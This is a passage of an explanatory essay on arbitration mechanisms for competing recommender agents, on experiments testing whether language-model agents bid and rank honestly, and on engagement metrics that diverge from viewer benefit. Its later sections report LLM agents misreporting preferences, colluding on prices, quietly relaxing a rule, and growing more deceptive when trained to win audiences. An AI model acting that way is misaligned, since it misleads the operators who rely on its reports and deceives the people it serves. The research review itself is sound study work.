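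Agents trained with eight cats also worked well with 14, and even the least-served cat got about four meals per episode on average, down from about eight. In another test, some cats had higher priority and the robot had a battery. All-Pay scored 195 for feeding, weighted by priority, compared with 112 for a single learner, and the battery ran out much less often. But the designers helped the auction in this test by blocking the charging agent's bids when the robot had plenty of power and boosting them when the battery was low. The single learner had no comparable help, and its reward didn't use the urgency weights that had worked well in the first test.

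### Why nobody proposes B

In the running example, the watch-time agent gets 10 if it chooses the video and 2 if the like agent does, so its control gain is 8. The like agent gets 8 if it chooses and 1 if the watch-time agent does, so its control gain is 7. The watch-time agent wins under W-learning, and also under Winner-Pays if ρ is small and the maximum bid is high enough. It shows video A, for a total of 11. No agent proposes video B, although it would bring the total to 13.

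With two agents, comparing control gains picks the better of their two favourites. The watch-time agent has the larger gain because 10 − 2 > 8 − 1, which rearranges to 10 + 1 > 2 + 8, so A's total is also larger than C's. The whole loss comes from leaving out the compromise. All-Pay does worse. If a third agent is indifferent between the videos, the platform shows C about 44% of the time, and the average total is 10.56.

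More honest bids would not help either. Suppose ρ is 0.1, bids may go up to 100, and control is worth 80 bid points to the watch-time agent and 70 to the like agent. If the like agent bids 69, the watch-time agent does best to bid 70. If the winner paid the second-highest bid instead of its own, both agents could safely bid their full values, but the watch-time agent would still win and show A.

The problem is that the penalty doesn't depend on what the winner does with control. With a bid of 70, the watch-time agent pays 7 whichever video it shows. It keeps 10 − 7 = 3 if it shows A and 7 − 7 = 0 if it shows B, so it has no reason to compromise. The Clarke charge is based on the harm that each choice does to the other agent. Under that charge, the watch-time agent would pay 7 for A but only 2 for B, so showing B would leave it with 5.

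With more agents, even the price of control can be too low. Suppose a third agent tracks shares and has the same values as the like agent (1, 6 and 8). The totals for A, B and C are now 12, 19 and 18. The control gains are 8, 7 and 7, so the watch-time agent still wins and shows A, which has the lowest total. It pays slightly more than 7 at most, because it has to beat only one rival at a time, but the other two agents lose 14 in total when it shows A instead of C. Shabadi and Mallik acknowledge this weakness. Their robot may cross the room for one urgent cat when it could feed several less urgent ones in the opposite corner, and they suggest considering the urgency of whole groups.

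A cat that loses one auction may still get fed after a later one, but the platform's choice for each view is final. Taking turns over many views would give an average total of 10.5, no better than drawing an agent at random.

Even so, Humphrys warns that a robot might never finish anything if its arbitrator keeps choosing actions that partly satisfy every agent. Averaging the agents' favourite actions is possible for a robot's motor speeds but not for a platform's choice of video, and Gupta and colleagues note that it can also make a system unstable.

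The platform can still choose B if it considers every video instead of only the agents' favourites. One way is to measure how much each agent would lose compared with its favourite, then choose the video whose largest loss is smallest. The largest loss is 7 for video A, 3 for B and 8 for C, so the platform chooses B. But this rule doesn't generally maximise the total. If B were worth only 3 for watch time and 2 for likes, its largest loss would also be 7, so it would tie with A even though A's total is 11 and B's would be 5.

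Humphrys's *Full list of action selection methods* mentions another method, Tony Prescott's suggestion to rank actions by the winner's gain minus the losses it causes the other agents. If the gain is the winner's value for the video, the watch-time agent scores 3 for A and 5 for B, and the like agent scores 3 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks first. The Clarke charge gives the same numbers.

The platform still has to find out what the losses are, though. If it relies on reports and charges only the agent that wins control, the like agent can report values of 0, 0 and 10 for A, B and C. The watch-time agent would then have to pay 10 for A or B and nothing for C, so it would show C, and the like agent would get 8 without paying. To prevent this, the platform has to charge the like agent for its influence too. It would then be collecting a value for every video from every agent and using the full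 Clarke rule, which leaves no control to auction.

The platform could also use a cloned Vickrey society, with one agent for each video and the total value as the reward. The agents would bid 11, 13 and 10, and B would win. But the platform would have to measure the total, and each agent would have to learn how its video affects both watch time and likes.

Finally, the platform could keep the auction for control and let the like agent pay the watch-time agent to switch to B. Both agents could gain from this deal, but if neither knows the other's values, they may fail to agree on a price, as can happen with any buyer and seller.

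## Do language-model agents respond to these incentives as theory predicts?

The theorems in the earlier sections assume that an agent knows its own values, understands the rule and sends whichever report serves it best. Language models often come close to this, but how close depends on the model, the rule and the wording of the prompt. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that only describe the payoffs in a prompt, so it shows how models act when told what their interests are, not what they would learn if their owners trained them on those payoffs.

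### Honest rankings in matching markets

Matching rules assign applicants to places without using payments. They make a good test because economists have proved which of them reward lying and measured how often people lie under each.

Under the Boston mechanism, which Boston once used for its schools, each school first fills its places with applicants who ranked it first. Suppose an applicant prefers school P, then Q, then R, and has low priority at P but high priority at Q, which has only one place. If they rank the schools honestly, P rejects them, and Q has already given its place to a lower-priority applicant who ranked it first, so they end up at R. They could have got into Q by falsely ranking it first. Under *deferred acceptance*, applicants can't gain by lying, because schools accept applicants only provisionally. In this example, Q would drop the lower-priority applicant when the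 honest one applied.

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested five such rules in markets with five applicants and five places. GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash played the applicants. Each agent's prompt included everyone's true preferences and an explanation of the rule, but not whether honesty was the best strategy. The researchers used five sets of preferences and three cover stories (jobs, high schools and nurseries), and ran 100 trials of each combination.

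The table compares the models' honesty with results from earlier experiments on people. The first two rows cover the two sets of preferences in which applicants can gain by lying under EADA, a variant of deferred acceptance that gives them better places. In the third row, applicants choose in random order.

| Rule | Can lying pay? | Honest models | Honest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | No | 95% | about 55% |
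| EADA | Yes | 87% | about 70% |
| Random order | No | 99–100% | 40–60% |

Theory predicts that agents will be more honest under deferred acceptance than under EADA. The models were, but people were more honest under EADA. The models also lied often under the Boston mechanism, so their honesty under the other mechanisms wasn't just a habit of copying the ranking in the prompt.

Lying under the Boston mechanism mostly worked. In one set of preferences, for instance, one applicant misreported especially often and usually got a place it liked at least as much as the one it would have got if everyone had been honest. Under EADA, few liars did better and many did worse, even where a well-chosen lie could have helped. Hoshino and colleagues couldn't tell whether these agents had misunderstood the rule or overthought their strategy. They also compared each outcome with one in which every agent was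 honest, so some of the gains and losses may be due to other agents' lies.

Other results fit the theory less well. Applicants never gain by lying under *top trading cycles*, which in effect lets them swap priorities, but Gemini was typically honest only 70% to 90% of the time under it, less than under EADA. GPT-5.2 was more honest under top trading cycles than under EADA. Agents also lied more when the prompt described a job market instead of a school market, although the incentives were identical.

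Some agents named the rule and its best strategy in their reasoning, though the prompt mentioned neither. They may have been recalling economics texts from their training data. A platform that invented its own mechanism couldn't rely on agents to recall the best strategy.

Even so, the rules worked better than leaving the agents to negotiate. A matching is stable if no applicant and school would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When the agents negotiated with randomly assigned partners, the figure never exceeded 60%.

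### Bids that don't have to be exact

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested a sealed-bid VCG auction for a single item, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. They designed its message format for Agent2Agent, a standard Google announced in 2025 for communication between software agents. Two models each played 30 auctions with three bidders, who valued the item at, for example, 40, 65 and 90.

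Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was 90 in all 30 auctions. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller and older model, bid its exact value only once, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. The bidder with the highest value won every auction with both models. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a mechanism's guarantee of honesty doesn't automatically hold for the agents that use it.

That is true in general, but this auction is a weak test of it. If the other bidders honestly bid 40 and 65, any bid above 65 wins the item at a price of 65, for a gain of 25. Llama 3.1 therefore lost nothing by bidding 75 or 100. Its imprecision would matter against a rival who valued the item at 80, because a bid of 75 would lose the auction and miss a gain of 10.

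Scout's perfect record is ambiguous too. The model may have understood the auction, or it may just have repeated the value in its prompt. An auction in which winners pay their own bid would distinguish these explanations, because a bidder who understood it would bid less than 90, but Albayaydh and Zhao didn't run one.

In one negotiation, two agents divided two goods, with 100 units of each. One agent valued the first good at 2 points a unit and the second at 1, and the other agent had the opposite values. Giving each agent all of its preferred good yields a combined 400 points, while splitting everything evenly yields 300, or 75% of the maximum. When the agents negotiated in ordinary language, successful deals averaged 75% of the maximum with Llama 3.1 and 76% with Scout, so the agents captured almost none of the gains from trade.

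With a fixed format for offers and a program that checked each message, the averages rose to 78% and 83%. For Scout, the format alone did just as well. In a third task, three agents had to agree on who would do which of five jobs, and they succeeded in only one of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that faults in the set-up contributed to the low success rate.

### Does VCG fail when values depend on the prompt?

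In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) argues that VCG can't be truthful for language models. Guo considers a model whose preferred option differs between two prompts. Under either prompt, the model could report the values it would have had under the other. Guo then constructs values for the other agents that make this false report profitable.

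Prompts could plausibly change a model's preferences, as the job and school stories suggest, but the thesis's measurements suggest that complete reversals are rare. Guo tested four older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, in games that required looking no more than two steps ahead. He estimated that they would depart from their best strategy 11% to 19% of the time through ordinary mistakes, and only 1.5% to 3.1% of the time because the prompt had reversed their preferences.

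A model can also report values from a different prompt. Any agent can report values it doesn't have, so VCG already has to deter false reports like this one.

The argument wrongly claims that the false report is profitable. Its proof reverses the sign of the VCG payment, so an agent receives money for harming the others. With the sign reversed, the watch-time agent in the running example would get 7 + 2 = 9 by reporting honestly and 10 + 7 = 17 by lying to force A, so it would lie even if its prompt never changed. With the correct sign, it gets 5 for honesty and 3 for the lie, as calculated earlier.

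Groves's result holds for any values, so choosing different ones can't make the thesis's proof work, and the argument doesn't refute the mechanism. It does raise a fair question about which values the mechanism should count. If an outside firm writes the prompt, the firm is the agent that matters. Suppose the firm values the videos at 10, 7 and 2 but instructs its model to value them at 10, 0 and 0. This has the same effect as a false report, and under the Clarke charge it leaves the firm with 3 instead of 5.

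If the operator writes the prompt and keeps it fixed, honesty is the model's best choice, whatever values the prompt gives it. The operator still has to choose the right prompt. If the prompt made the watch-time agent value A at 20, the wrong video would be chosen even though the reports were honest and the charges correct. The prompt also has to stay fixed until the decision takes effect. If a new instruction lowered the agent's value for B from 7 to 3 after it had reported, it would be left with only 1 from B, instead of the 3 it would have had from A.

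A more serious problem arises if agents can write text that other agents read before reporting. Suppose the like agent persuades the watch-time agent that C is worth 9 in watch time instead of 2. The reported totals become 11, 13 and 17, and C wins. The like agent pays 1 and keeps 7, instead of the 3 it would have kept if everyone had been honest, and the platform gets 10 instead of 13. Groves's proof doesn't cover agents that influence one another's reports. The operator would have to stop agents from reading one another's messages until all the reports were in.

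Guo recommends replacing VCG with *obviously strategy-proof* mechanisms, in which the worst result of honesty at each step is at least as good as the best result of lying. These may well suit models that reason poorly about complicated rules. But they are also all truthful in the ordinary sense and, like VCG, rely on stable values. The thesis therefore adds an allowance for preferences that change partway through.

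### Selfish or cooperative play

A prompt can also change how a model pursues its interests when its payoffs stay the same. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied this with Google's Gemini Pro. One of their games was the *Kelly mechanism*, which divides a resource such as network capacity in proportion to the agents' bids and charges each agent its bid. An agent that values the whole resource at 2 and bids *x* against a rival's bid of *y* gets

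2*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

If two such agents each act in their own interest, both bid 0.5 and each gets a payoff of 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half the resource, but its payoff rises to 0.9. Either agent could then raise its payoff to 1.21, at the other's expense, by bidding about 0.35.

Agents prompted to maximise only their current-round payoff settled on the selfish equilibrium. With a different prompt and ten rounds, they cut their bids and approached the best joint result. But that prompt included an explanation that lower bids would help everyone, a suggestion to signal with a low bid, and instructions to match low bids and punish high ones. The result therefore shows that the model can carry out a plan for cooperation, but doesn't show that it would have come up with one.

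Whether such cooperation is good depends on whose payoffs are counted. Yao and colleagues call the low-bid outcome socially optimal because they add up only the bidders' payoffs, but an operator that relied on the bids for revenue would call it collusion.

Their other game was *Cournot competition*, in which each agent chooses a quantity and every unit makes all units less profitable. With two agents, the payoff from choosing *x* while the other chooses *y* was 15*x* − *x*(*x* + *y*). Selfish agents choose 5 each and earn 25 each, while the best joint plan is 3.75 each, which earns each agent 28.1. In one run, both agents started at 5 and reached 3.75 by the fifth round. When the researchers made one agent jump to 5.625, the other responded with 5. Choosing 4.69 would have earned it the most, so it gave up a little profit to punish the first agent. It went back to 3.75 after its opponent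 made a large concession. It played selfishly in the final round, when its choice could no longer affect later rounds.

Cooperation broke down when the agents' values were very different. It also broke down in larger groups when the agents saw only the total quantity, even though the total is all they need to calculate their payoffs. A platform worried about coordination could therefore try publishing only totals. But Yao and colleagues describe just a few runs, and the agents in this condition became erratic rather than reliably competitive.

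### Are high prices a sign of collusion?

Most research on collusion between language-model agents concerns prices. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues claim to have run the first experiments on whether such agents collude without being told to. Earlier pricing algorithms had to learn in a particular market, whereas a firm can deploy a language model with only a prompt.

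*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that GPT-4 agents in experiments by Fish and colleagues quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in wording moved the prices up or down. The survey also describes an auction with many buyers and sellers, where sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Regulatory oversight reduced the collusion, and pressure from an authority figure increased it. Nearly all this evidence comes from simulated markets.

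Tran and Yu (2026) point out in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that high prices alone don't prove collusion. A cartel lasts only if its members punish anyone who undercuts them. Without punishment, prices may be high because the agents misjudge the market. To tell these cases apart, Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared its rival's next move in the two versions. A response of 1 means the rival matched the full cut, for example by following the agent from 1.81 to 1.63. A firm that only maximised its current profit would have a response between 0.29 and 0.44.

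Of nine prompted models that set prices, only GPT-5.2 punished rivals' price cuts. Its average response was 1.01, and only two of its eight sessions had cartel-like prices. Other models kept prices high for reasons unrelated to their rivals. For example, Qwen3-8B priced well above the monopoly level, but moved close to it when the researchers multiplied all money amounts by 10. A change of currency unit wouldn't affect a real cartel, so the model was probably reacting to the size of the numbers. In a separate trading game, GPT-5.5, the newest model tested, traded at almost exactly the competitive level.

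A model's written reasoning is a poor guide to its behaviour. Tran and Yu found that most agents that wrote about price wars never started one. The finance survey cites another experiment in which the model whose stated reasoning best matched its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level.

Agents may also collude outside markets. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites an experiment by Shi and colleagues in which collusion appeared in 94% of runs across ten models, either through an open agreement or because one agent quietly relaxed a rule. It also cites evidence that, when they can't communicate, models from the same family are more likely to make the same choice. A platform that used one model for the agents that optimise watch time and likes might therefore make it easier for them to coordinate. Telling agents not to collude may not help. In one set of Cournot markets, a rule was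 unreliable when it appeared only in the prompt but worked when the system enforced it.

None of these experiments tested whether language models would find the joint lies that defeat VCG charges.

### What agents learn when they train on their payoffs

Tran and Yu also tested incentives more directly by using reinforcement learning to train small language models, with up to 4 billion parameters, on the profits the models earned. The table shows typical results for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, when it later set prices against a copy of itself. A profit index of 0 means competitive profits and 1 means the profits of a perfect cartel.

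| Opponent during training | Profit index | Response to a 10% price cut |
|---|---|---|
| No training | −1.69 | 0.00 |
| A copy of itself | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| A rival that copied its last price | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| A rival that kept undercutting it | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Before training, the model charged such high prices that it earned far less than a competitive firm. When trained against a copy of itself, it learned to set its price a fixed amount above its costs, whatever its rival did. Against a rival that copied its prices, it learned that undercutting was unprofitable, but it never learned to punish a rival for undercutting. Against a rival that undercut it, it learned to match the cuts. The last two versions earned the same cartel-like profits, but only the one that matched cuts could defend them. Even then, its response was strong enough to make a 10% cut unprofitable in only four of nine training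 runs.

A price war would have stopped the undercutting rival and been profitable in the long run, but the models hardly ever tried one, so none discovered this by itself. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into the training, the models learned to wage them, though in three of four runs they did so mostly in situations like those used in the forced price wars.

Agents can also appear to collude because they failed to explore. In the trading game, simple Q-learning agents traded cautiously, as cartel members would, yet they didn't react when a rival traded more aggressively. Random noise had made aggressive trades look bad early in training, so the agents had stopped trying them.

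The same problem could affect a platform that trained its agents with Clarke charges. Suppose the watch-time agent starts out reporting 10, 0, 0 while the like agent is honest. The watch-time agent gets 3 after the charge. It would get 5 if B won, but B wins only if it reports more than 5 for B. An agent that tried only small changes to its report would never discover that it could do better. Without charges, an agent that started out honest might stay honest only because it hadn't yet tried a large enough lie.

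## What if the agents are honest but the metrics are misleading?

A truthful mechanism gives the platform an accurate total of what its agents value. If minutes watched and likes are poor measures of what viewers value, the platform will still show the wrong videos. Suppose the running example again includes the fourth video, D, and somebody could measure how much each video benefits the viewer.

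| Video | Watch time | Likes | Sum | Benefit to viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 9 | 9 |

With honest reports, B wins and the viewer gets 3. The Clarke charges work as before, so the agents still have no reason to lie. But if the like agent lied by reporting 10 for C and 0 for the rest, C would win and the viewer would get 6 instead of 3.

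The platform can make C win by putting enough weight on likes, but no positive weights make D win, because B beats it on both metrics. Under Roberts's theorem, the platform can also add a fixed amount to each video's total, but agents that track only minutes and likes can't tell it what those amounts should be.

Platforms rely on *engagement*, which includes watching, liking, replying and sharing, partly for convenience. The researcher Ziv Epstein, quoted in Stanford (2026), says they use it as their main measure of interest because it is easy to measure.

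### Paying for the part that shows

Employers had this problem long before online platforms did. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. They begin with a dispute over paying teachers according to test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the tests covered.

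Suppose a video team is content to work 10 hours a day for a fixed wage, and working *h* hours instead reduces its payoff by (*h* − 10)²/2. It spends *m* hours raising watch time, which the platform measures, and *u* hours checking facts, which nobody measures. The work is worth 2√(*mu*) to the platform. On a fixed wage, the team doesn't mind how it divides its day, so it can follow a request to spend 5 hours on each task, which gives the platform a value of 10.

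Now the platform adds a bonus of 1 for each hour's worth of extra watch time. The team works 11 hours, all on watch time, so the platform gets nothing. A tiny bonus would do the same damage, because an hour of work takes the team the same effort whichever task it goes to. If the tasks were less interchangeable, the shift would be smaller.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of some of the work. More generally, the case for rewarding one task weakens as the tasks that compete with it for attention become harder to measure. They also recommend separating the tasks into different jobs. With two teams on fixed wages, the platform gets a value of 20 from 10 hours on each task. If one team works only on watch time and receives the bonus, it works 11 hours while the other still spends 10 checking facts. The value rises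 to 20.98, for an extra cost of 0.5.

A fixed wage suits a team of people better than a program in training. The program can't learn from a reward that never changes, so its owner needs some signal for the unmeasured task, even a poor one.

### Weighing imperfect signals

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, asked how a platform should weight several such signals. In their model, two creators compete for the top place in a viewer's feed, and one creator's item is more valuable to the viewer. For each behaviour, such as a like, the platform's prediction for an item is the sum of four parts:

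prediction = value + bias + noise + manipulation

Bias covers reasons for the behaviour that are unrelated to value. Noise comes from limited data. Manipulation is whatever the creator adds with some effort, for instance by using a misleading title.

Let *F* be the gap between the average predictions for the better and the worse item, which the paper calls value-faithfulness, and let *V* be the variance of the noise. The best weight for the viewer is proportional to

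*F* / *V*

Suppose *F* is 3 for likes and 1 for watch time, but *V* is 9 for likes and 1 for watch time, because likes are rare. Watch time should then get three times the weight of likes, even though likes are more faithful signs. With these weights, the platform ranks the better item first 84% of the time, compared with 78% if it weights each behaviour by *F* alone.

In this model, manipulation doesn't change which weights are best for the viewer. Both creators find manipulation equally hard and compete for the same prize, so they manipulate equally and the effects cancel out. They still waste effort on it, and they do better if the platform favours behaviours that are hard to manipulate. They waste little effort when noise is very low or very high, because a slightly better score then rarely changes who wins.

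When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each one, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. Internal evidence later linked the weight on anger to more misinformation and low-quality content.

Milli and colleagues tested their formula on Facebook data covering about 70 million web links, using it to rank popular links from 2017 by six reactions. They had no direct measure of value, so they counted a "love" reaction as one unit and valued the others by how closely they tracked it. The formula's weights produced more value than Facebook's own weights or weights based on *F* alone. Its top links also contained less misinformation and came from better sources. The second finding is more convincing because its measures came from fact-checkers and outside ratings of websites. But the test only reordered past data, so creators could not respond to the new ranking.

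### When clickbait and quality rise together

Manipulation in that model wastes creators' effort but doesn't bother the viewer. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, let creators choose both an amount of quality, *q*, and an amount of clickbait or similar tricks, *g*. In their simplest example,

- engagement is *q* + *g*
- the creator's cost is *q* + γ*g*, with γ below 1, so tricks are cheaper than quality
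- the viewer's benefit is *q* − *g*/*t* + α, where *t* is the viewer's tolerance for tricks and α is the benefit of a video made with no effort

The viewer leaves if the benefit would be negative, so a creator who wants more engagement adds tricks until the viewer is about to leave. After that, any further trick has to come with enough quality to keep the viewer, so *q* = *g*/*t* − α, and quality, clickbait and engagement rise together. Immorlica and colleagues prove that items with more tricks never have less quality if tricks cost something and all viewers are equally tolerant. If tolerance varies, the pattern holds among items aimed at each group of viewers but not necessarily across the whole platform.

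High engagement can therefore indicate quality without indicating benefit. Suppose there are two creators, each values being shown at 1, and *t* and α are both 1. The paper's formulas then give these averages for the item the viewer sees.

| How the platform ranks | Quality | Tricks | Benefit to viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement, tricks are free | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| By engagement, tricks cost half as much as quality | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
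| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Random choice can do better than engagement ranking because it gives creators no reason to use tricks. The paper proves that it always does better when viewers are equally tolerant and α is positive. With two kinds of viewers, either method can do better.

The paper also proves that, when viewers are equally tolerant, quality falls as tricks take more effort, because creators keep using them and have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would make them easier to game. But in the table, when tricks take no effort, quality rises from 0.14 to 0.67 while the viewer's benefit drops from 0.08 to zero.

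Ranking by engagement can even produce less total engagement than ranking by quality. This can happen when viewers differ widely in tolerance, because each creator then aims at a small group and invests little. Ranking by quality is difficult, though, because platforms can rarely observe quality directly.

### Viewers who watch more than they want to

Even without clickbait, viewers may keep watching things they would rather not. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to emptying a bowl of potato chips at a party. A host who sees the empty bowl as a sign of enjoyment will refill it, although the guest may have hoped the host would take it away.

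They model a viewer with an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each video gives the reflective self an average value of *v*, but costs *W*, the value of doing something else. After each video, the reflective self stays interested with probability *q*. The impulsive self insists on another video with probability *p*, whatever the reflective self wants. The average session length and the net benefit to the reflective self are

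length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The second part of each formula covers the videos the viewer watches after losing interest. If the benefit would be negative, the reflective self stays away. With *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1, the formulas give the following results.

| Videos on offer | *q* | *p* | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
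| More lasting interest | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Even harder | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

In one model, a platform that wants only to make its viewers happy goes wrong because it treats their behaviour as a record of their preferences. When sessions grow from five videos to six, it can't tell from this whether viewers are better or worse off. If it keeps making its videos harder to stop watching, engagement rises until viewers suddenly quit.

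Videos that are hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable, so they aren't always bad for viewers. Suppose *v* rises by 0.8*p*. Raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 then increases the benefit from 2.5 to 3.5, and raising *p* above 0.5 reduces it.

Users can try to correct a platform's recommendations by skipping what tempts them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how far ahead they must plan for this to be worthwhile. One example is a person who wants calm music while working but gets drawn in by a favourite singer. Their reflective self decides whether to start listening, their impulsive self decides for how long, and the algorithm recommends whatever is predicted to keep them listening longest.

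Suppose calm music is worth 5 to the listener and the singer is worth 4. Skipping the singer costs 4 now and gains 1 at each later step, once the algorithm has switched to calm music. The listener skips only if their planning horizon is longer than

5 / (5 − 4) = 5 steps

A listener with a shorter horizon gives in every time, and the algorithm keeps recommending the singer. The closer the two options are in value, the longer the horizon has to be. This threshold applies when other users' behaviour favours the singer so strongly that partial skipping wouldn't change the recommendation. If enough users want calm music, the listener doesn't need this foresight.

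A button for signalling disinterest shortens the required horizon, as long as pressing it takes a little effort. Suppose the singer holds listeners twice as long as calm music does, and pressing the button takes 0.5 units of effort. The listener can press it to steer the algorithm away from the singer and still play the singer almost half the time. The required horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5. These results assume that listeners know what each option is worth to them and that the algorithm already has an accurate model of their strategies. Shirali didn't test the results on real users.

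### What Twitter users said about their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tests whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want. Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order without knowing which list each came from.

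Participants preferred the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm to the recent tweets by only 0.06 standard deviations, and for political tweets they preferred the recent ones by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, cited by Milli and colleagues, people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it.

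The audit is good evidence that time spent and stated preferences diverge, particularly in politics. It doesn't show lasting harm, because participants gave their reactions at one point in time. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram found that ranking had no significant effect on political hostility over up to three months. The audit's sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall.

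Immorlica and colleagues used survey data from the same project to test their prediction about clickbait and quality. They treated an angry tone as clickbait and the number of likes as a measure of quality. Angrier tweets did get more likes, but the correlation was weak, at 0.13 in the algorithm's feed. Likes are also a doubtful measure of quality, because clickbait is meant to increase engagement, including likes.

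### Language models that compete for an audience

Language models can write the content as well as rank it. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over an audience when selling products, campaigning for election and posting about the news. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini picked the one they preferred. The researchers trained the model on the winning messages. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

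The table gives results for the second version. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against the untrained model exceeded 50%. GPT-4o judged whether messages misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | Deceptive before training | Deceptive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen3-8B | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
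| Elections | Qwen3-8B | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen3-8B | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another overstated the death toll of a bombing, giving it as 80 instead of 78. Deception increased even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful.

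The paper's headline figures need careful reading because its abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share from Llama with a 22.3% rise in disinformation from Qwen. Even after the largest increase, 188.6% more disinformation on social media, more than 95% of Qwen's posts contained none. Llama gained engagement in the same task while becoming less deceptive, so winning an audience doesn't always require more deception. Deception doesn't always increase sales either, since Qwen misrepresented products more often after training but sold hardly any more.

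The audiences were simulated, but El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches by Llama. The people chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%.

A mechanism that makes agents honest with the arbitrator wouldn't stop them from deceiving readers. A model that invents a higher death toll for its post can accurately report that the post will attract the most engagement, and the arbitrator will then choose it.

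### Do surveys and controls help?

The most direct remedy is to ask people what they want. Milli and colleagues reordered the roughly 20 tweets they had collected for each participant, putting those the participant wanted to see at the top. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But it became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the reader's political opponents. It contained about as much hostility towards those opponents as the algorithm's feed, and less towards the reader's own side.

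When participants rated several tweets equally, the researchers favoured those without hostility towards either side. This small change greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. The test may understate what a platform could do with all its tweets, because the researchers had only 20 to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm.

Ratings are also scarce outside experiments, which lowers the weight they should get under the *F*/*V* formula. Suppose watch time has an *F* and a *V* of 1. Survey answers have an *F* of 5, but so few people respond that their *V* is 100. The survey should then get only a twentieth of the weight of watch time. If better predictions cut its *V* to 5, the two should get equal weight. Kuaishou's questionnaire system is one attempt to learn from scarce answers.

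Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the effects of design choices such as autoplay and enforced breaks depend on the content. Autoplay does little harm when viewers would choose the next video anyway, but it does more harm when they are struggling to stop.

In the running example, the platform could add a third agent that predicts each viewer's benefit from surveys. If all three agents are honest, the totals for A, B, C and D become 13, 16, 16 and 18, so the platform shows D. But if the new agent underestimates D's benefit by 3, D's total falls to 15, and the platform goes back to showing B or C. Creators would also have a reason to seek good survey answers by whatever means were easiest, as they already do with clicks.
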